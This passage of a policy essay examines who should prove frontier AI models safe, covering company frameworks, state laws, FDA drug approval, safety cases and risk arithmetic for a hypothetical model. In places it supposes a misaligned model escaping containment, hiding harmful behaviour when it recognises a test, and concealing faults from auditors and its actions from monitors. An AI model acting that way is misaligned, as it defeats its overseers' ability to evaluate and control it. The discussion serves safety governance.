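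The rule about halting raised a similar difficulty. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but on August 18 it was still planning the update. Meanwhile, some work on Astra continued under the stricter controls. OpenAI may have considered those controls the safeguards the framework called for. To check whether they were, an outsider would need a published standard for Critical safeguards, and the August announcements don't contain one.

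A competitor's actions can also lighten the burden. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and remain more cautious than the competitor.

A company can also revise a burden of proof it finds hard to meet, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, published in September 2023, set out levels of capability and the protections each would require. GovAI, a research organization that studies how to govern AI, counts 11 other companies that later adopted similar frameworks in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, from early 2026, dropped some of the earlier commitments. GovAI thought on balance that admitting constraints was better than keeping commitments the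 company wouldn't follow in practice. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that people had relied on those commitments when making important decisions, and he describes flexibility as the new version's fundamental design principle. Both can be right, because an honest policy is more useful than a false one, but people who believed the first policy now have less reason to rely on the next.

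Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, separates recommendations for the whole industry from Anthropic's own plans and provides for regular risk reports with some external review. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, has been able to request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. The duty to write the reports is like a burden of production in court, because the company must supply evidence. A reviewer of the fifth model would also want to know which finding in the report would stop the project.

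### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns part of this voluntary system into law. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also assess those risks, publish summaries of the assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who act as whistleblowers.

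A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. This makes its promises more believable but also gives it a reason to promise less. The law lets the company decide how much risk its framework allows. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the California law and the European Union's code of practice for AI.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million.

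Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and imposes similar duties. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. How much these audits reveal will depend on whether auditors check only that a company followed its own procedures or also that the procedures make its models safe, which is much harder.

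The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

So the invented developer could satisfy all four sets of rules and still train its fifth model without proving to anyone outside the company that the model was safe. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by forbidding the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Even under that bill, the state would normally have had to prove in court that the risk was unreasonable.

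Ordinary liability law also puts the burden of proof on whoever sues, and it applies only after the harm. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI regulation. He doesn't think liability is enough without regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Liability is least adequate for irreversible errors, because a lawsuit can't compensate anyone for human extinction and a company can't lose more than it is worth, however large the damages.

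### How drug companies came to need proof first

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. If the evidence is inconclusive, the drug stays off the market. The company pays for the trials, but FDA reviewers decide whether the results are good enough.

Congress reached this arrangement in stages. In 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. The next year, Congress passed a law requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But they could start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

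In 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly judged the application incomplete, and each new submission restarted the review period. While she was still asking for better evidence, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. In 1962, Congress changed the default so that a drug needed the FDA's explicit approval, and it also required the company to show that the drug worked.

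Nobody can know exactly how a drug affects people until someone takes it. Companies therefore begin with laboratory and animal studies, then run a small trial and then larger ones, and the results of each stage have to justify the next. The fifth model could go through similar stages, from training on isolated machines to limited research use and then release.

The comparison with drug trials has limits. A bad drug in a small trial mostly harms the volunteers, whereas a misaligned model that escaped from an early test could harm everyone. A model could also recognize that it is being tested and hide harmful behavior until the test is over, which a drug can't do. Both differences are reasons to require stronger evidence in the early stages of AI development than in the early stages of drug development.

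### Proposals that would move the burden further

In June 2026, Amodei himself made the comparison with drugs, cars and airplanes. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes his view that the release of frontier models should be "blocked or reversed" if the models don't meet high safety standards.

Amodei's November outline for legislation has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that helps build better AI, and limits on the pace of frontier development. It would let the government block risky training. He wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can mostly exceed.

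The speed limit is his proposed wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. A waiting period alone leaves the burden of proof on the evaluators. It gives them time to look for a reason to stop the developer, but if no one finds one, the developer can proceed when the wait ends, as a drug company could after 60 days under the 1938 law. For the fifth model, a reviewer should ask whether the evaluators could extend the wait if their results were unclear. Kelsey could, and that kept thalidomide off the American market.

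In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's own pledge of 14 days far too little. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. After reading the pledge, he thought 85 would have been more accurate, and he still wants the car to stop. Anthropic calls the pledge a small first step, but even a much longer wait would not answer his objection if the company could speed up again without having found out where the danger lies.

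The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, proposes the opposite default. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Its signatories include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks. Anyone who wanted to lift the ban would have to persuade scientists in general, not only a company's own reviewers.

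The public support condition makes more sense as a demand for consent from those who would bear the risk than as evidence of safety, since people can be enthusiastic about something dangerous. The short statement doesn't specify who would decide when both conditions had been met. It also covers only superintelligence, so the invented developer and its critics would probably argue about whether the fifth model counted.

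| Rule | Status | What the developer must do | Must it prove safety first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Assess risks, publish and follow a framework, report incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a framework, report incidents | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly outside audits from 2028 | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Form a safety team, hire outside auditors | No |
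| US drug law | In force | Run trials and submit the results | Yes |
| Amodei's outline | Proposal | Assess risks, accept outside tests and evaluators, wait | Not in every case, but the government could block it |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Proposal | Not build superintelligence | Yes, and win public support |

### Whether international law already requires precaution

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI, even though nobody has established how likely human extinction is. They base this duty on two principles taken together. The first is the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law, so governments can't use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing about a threat of extinction. The second is the right to life in human rights law,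 which requires states to protect people as well as refrain from killing them.

They also find a gap in existing rules. The EU's AI Act requires a way to shut down certain systems but doesn't directly address extinction, and neither does the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding treaty on AI.

The argument is about what states owe people, so even if it is correct, it doesn't directly require the hypothetical developer to prove anything. Like the Rio wording, the state's duty requires some action but leaves most of the decision open. A government might meet it by requiring audits, licensing large training runs or banning them.

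Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute what the precautionary principle requires. In a case the International Court of Justice decided in 2010, Argentina had sued Uruguay over pulp mills on a river between them. Argentina argued that a precautionary approach meant Uruguay had to prove the mills wouldn't harm the environment. The court accepted that such an approach might help to interpret the treaty between the two countries, but not that it reversed the burden of proof. A court could therefore agree that precaution applies to AI and still expect a model's critics to supply the evidence. If governments want developers to carry the burden, they would do better to say so in a statute or a treaty.

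### Whether the burden would mainly protect the leaders

Safety rules can help the companies that are already ahead. Monitoring that uses a fifth as much computing power as the work itself, for example, is easier for a giant company to afford than for a new one. According to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

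Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race for market share and investors' money is likely to end badly. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly on a plan from Amodei, the head of the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if Amodei's concern is sincere, his company has an enormous financial interest in what the rules say.

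Some details of the plan don't look like regulatory capture. An incumbent seeking protection would probably want a federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits, and Amodei opposes both provisions. Other details could still favor Anthropic, because if every company slowed down equally, the leading company would keep its lead.

Motives don't show whether a rule is good. A tobacco company may support a ban on selling cigarettes to children because it hopes to improve its image, and the ban can still be right. But the objection is a strong reason to keep developers from choosing the standard, the auditors and the judge. The revenue limits in state laws reduce the burden on small companies, but they also exempt a small company that builds something dangerous. A rule based on what a model can do would avoid that problem, though officials would need a reliable way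 to assess the model's capabilities before it is trained.

### What a safety case contains

A developer that bears the burden of proof can present its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument of the kind Barrett and colleagues examined. British offshore oil companies have had to produce safety cases since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The regulator has to accept the case before a platform can operate.

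The case starts with a claim, which should be narrow enough to test. The invented developer could claim that using the fifth model for research on isolated machines for six months carries less than a 1% risk of catastrophe, whereas "the fifth model is safe" would be too vague. To release the model to the public later, the developer would need a new case, because the first one relies on the machines being isolated.

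The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. OpenAI's framework lists several arguments a company could make about a misaligned model. The model might be unable to do serious harm on its own. It might reliably act on human values in new situations, or reliably follow instructions that rule out the harm. People and other AI systems might catch and stop any harmful action. Or the model might lack access to the tools and connections it would need to cause harm.

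The fifth model may be too capable for the developer to use the argument from inability. The arguments from values and instructions depend on the model being aligned, which is the point in dispute. Oversight and restricted access could work even if the model is misaligned, so they protect against a mistake about alignment. But this protection is not fully independent of the alignment assessment, because a model that can hide a fault from the auditors may also be able to hide its actions from the monitors.

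Each part of the argument then needs evidence, such as audits, examinations of the model's internal workings, or records of attempts to break out of the isolated machines. The case should include bad results and state its assumptions, so that someone can notice when an assumption stops being true. For example, if the argument relies on the machines having no internet access, connecting one to the internet can invalidate the whole case.

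A safety case also needs people who will try to prove it wrong. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case had been completed about a year earlier. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. An independent company was also involved, but it didn't check the case properly.

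AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine their models more closely. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. A reviewer should find out whether such assessors can choose what to investigate, publish a conclusion the company dislikes, and delay the project while a serious objection remains unanswered. Assessors who can do only the first two can inform the decision, but the company still makes it.

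### What would lower the risk from the fifth model

The hypothetical developer estimates the risk at 3.4%. If a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as success would be good, the developer needs to get the risk below about 1%.

Passing its usual audit again with new scenarios would probably lower a developer's estimated risk only slightly. Of the 870 hypothetical developers with good audits, 60 would have a hidden fault in the fifth model. Their audits missed those faults, probably because of something about the faults or the audits that hasn't changed. If 54 of the 60 passed again, along with 770 of the other 810, the share with a fault would fall only from 6.9% to 6.6%, and the risk of catastrophe from 3.4% to 3.3%.

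A different kind of test, like the one in the earlier example that catches 80% of hidden faults and raises no false alarms, would reduce the risk much further, to 0.7%. To show that a test is that good, the developer could have one team deliberately build models with hidden faults and another team look for the faults without knowing which models have them.

The developer could also make a fault less dangerous. So far it has assumed that a hidden fault leads to catastrophe half the time. Suppose an outside team used deliberately misaligned models to make 30 realistic, independent attempts to escape from the isolated machines, and all failed. By the rule of three, the chance of a successful escape would probably be below 10%. If escape were the only route to catastrophe, and the fifth model were no better at escaping than the models tested, the risk would be at most about 0.7%, even without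 a better test for faults.

The table shows the effect on the developer's estimate and on that of the more suspicious person, who initially gave a hidden fault a 50% probability. The figures are illustrative, and the last row assumes the two improvements work independently.

| Evidence | Developer's estimate | More suspicious person's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier audits only | 3.4% | 20% |
| The same audit again | 3.3% | 19% |
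| New test for hidden faults | 0.7% | 5.9% |
| Strong evidence of containment | 0.7% | 4% |
| New test and containment | 0.15% | 1.2% |

With both improvements, the two people's estimates still differ by a factor of eight, but the suspicious person's estimate is now close to the 1% limit. They could agree in advance on what further result would bring it below the limit.

The figures in the last row also depend on the safety case being sound. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it contains a serious mistake and the risk is really still 3.4%. The developer's overall estimate would then be

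0.95 × 0.15% + 0.05 × 3.4% ≈ 0.31%,

about twice as high as before. If independent reviewers searched hard enough to reduce the chance of such a mistake to 1%, the overall estimate would fall to about 0.18%. At this point, checking the existing argument does more good than adding another favorable audit.

Evidence of containment would no longer help justify a public release. The developer would instead need much stronger evidence that the model was aligned, or safeguards that worked outside its own buildings.

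### When nobody can meet the burden

Opponents of such requirements argue that a burden nobody can meet is a ban. In practice they are right, because if no developer can show that superintelligence would be safe, a rule requiring proof stops everyone from building it.

That may still be the correct result. At a limit of 1%, a developer that can't get its estimate below 3.4% shouldn't build the fifth model even by its own calculation. The risk is the same whether or not the rule is called a ban. The law also in effect bans a drug if its maker can't show that it's safe, and few people conclude that the company should be allowed to sell the drug until somebody works out how to test it.

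The limit still needs a justification. If the loss would be only 10 times the gain, a 1% standard would forbid a model with a 3.4% risk even though it was worth building. The developer could fairly object in that case, but it would have to argue about the size of the loss, because a standard can be hard to meet without being too strict.

OpenAI's own rule for Critical models works like a ban that lasts until someone meets the burden of proof, because it requires a halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards. A few weeks after OpenAI first suspected Astra was a Critical model, it decided its safeguards were adequate. An optimist could see this as evidence that temporary bans push companies to solve problems quickly. A critic could reply that a company judging itself was always likely to find a solution in time for the release. An independent judge applying a standard published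 beforehand could have helped settle who was right.

A company that binds itself to a very demanding standard that it can't meet may also abandon it when competitors carry on. GovAI raised this concern about commitments that a company won't follow. A law that binds all the competitors is more stable, although companies will lobby to change it and some may move abroad.

Supporters of a ban can make it less likely to become permanent by accident. They can specify which results would lift it, pay for research that might produce them, and allow reversible work. For the fifth model, a regulator might permit small isolated training runs, require outside teams to test the containment and the search for hidden faults, and review the evidence every year. A developer that didn't meet the standard at the first review would have to wait, but would know what to work on.
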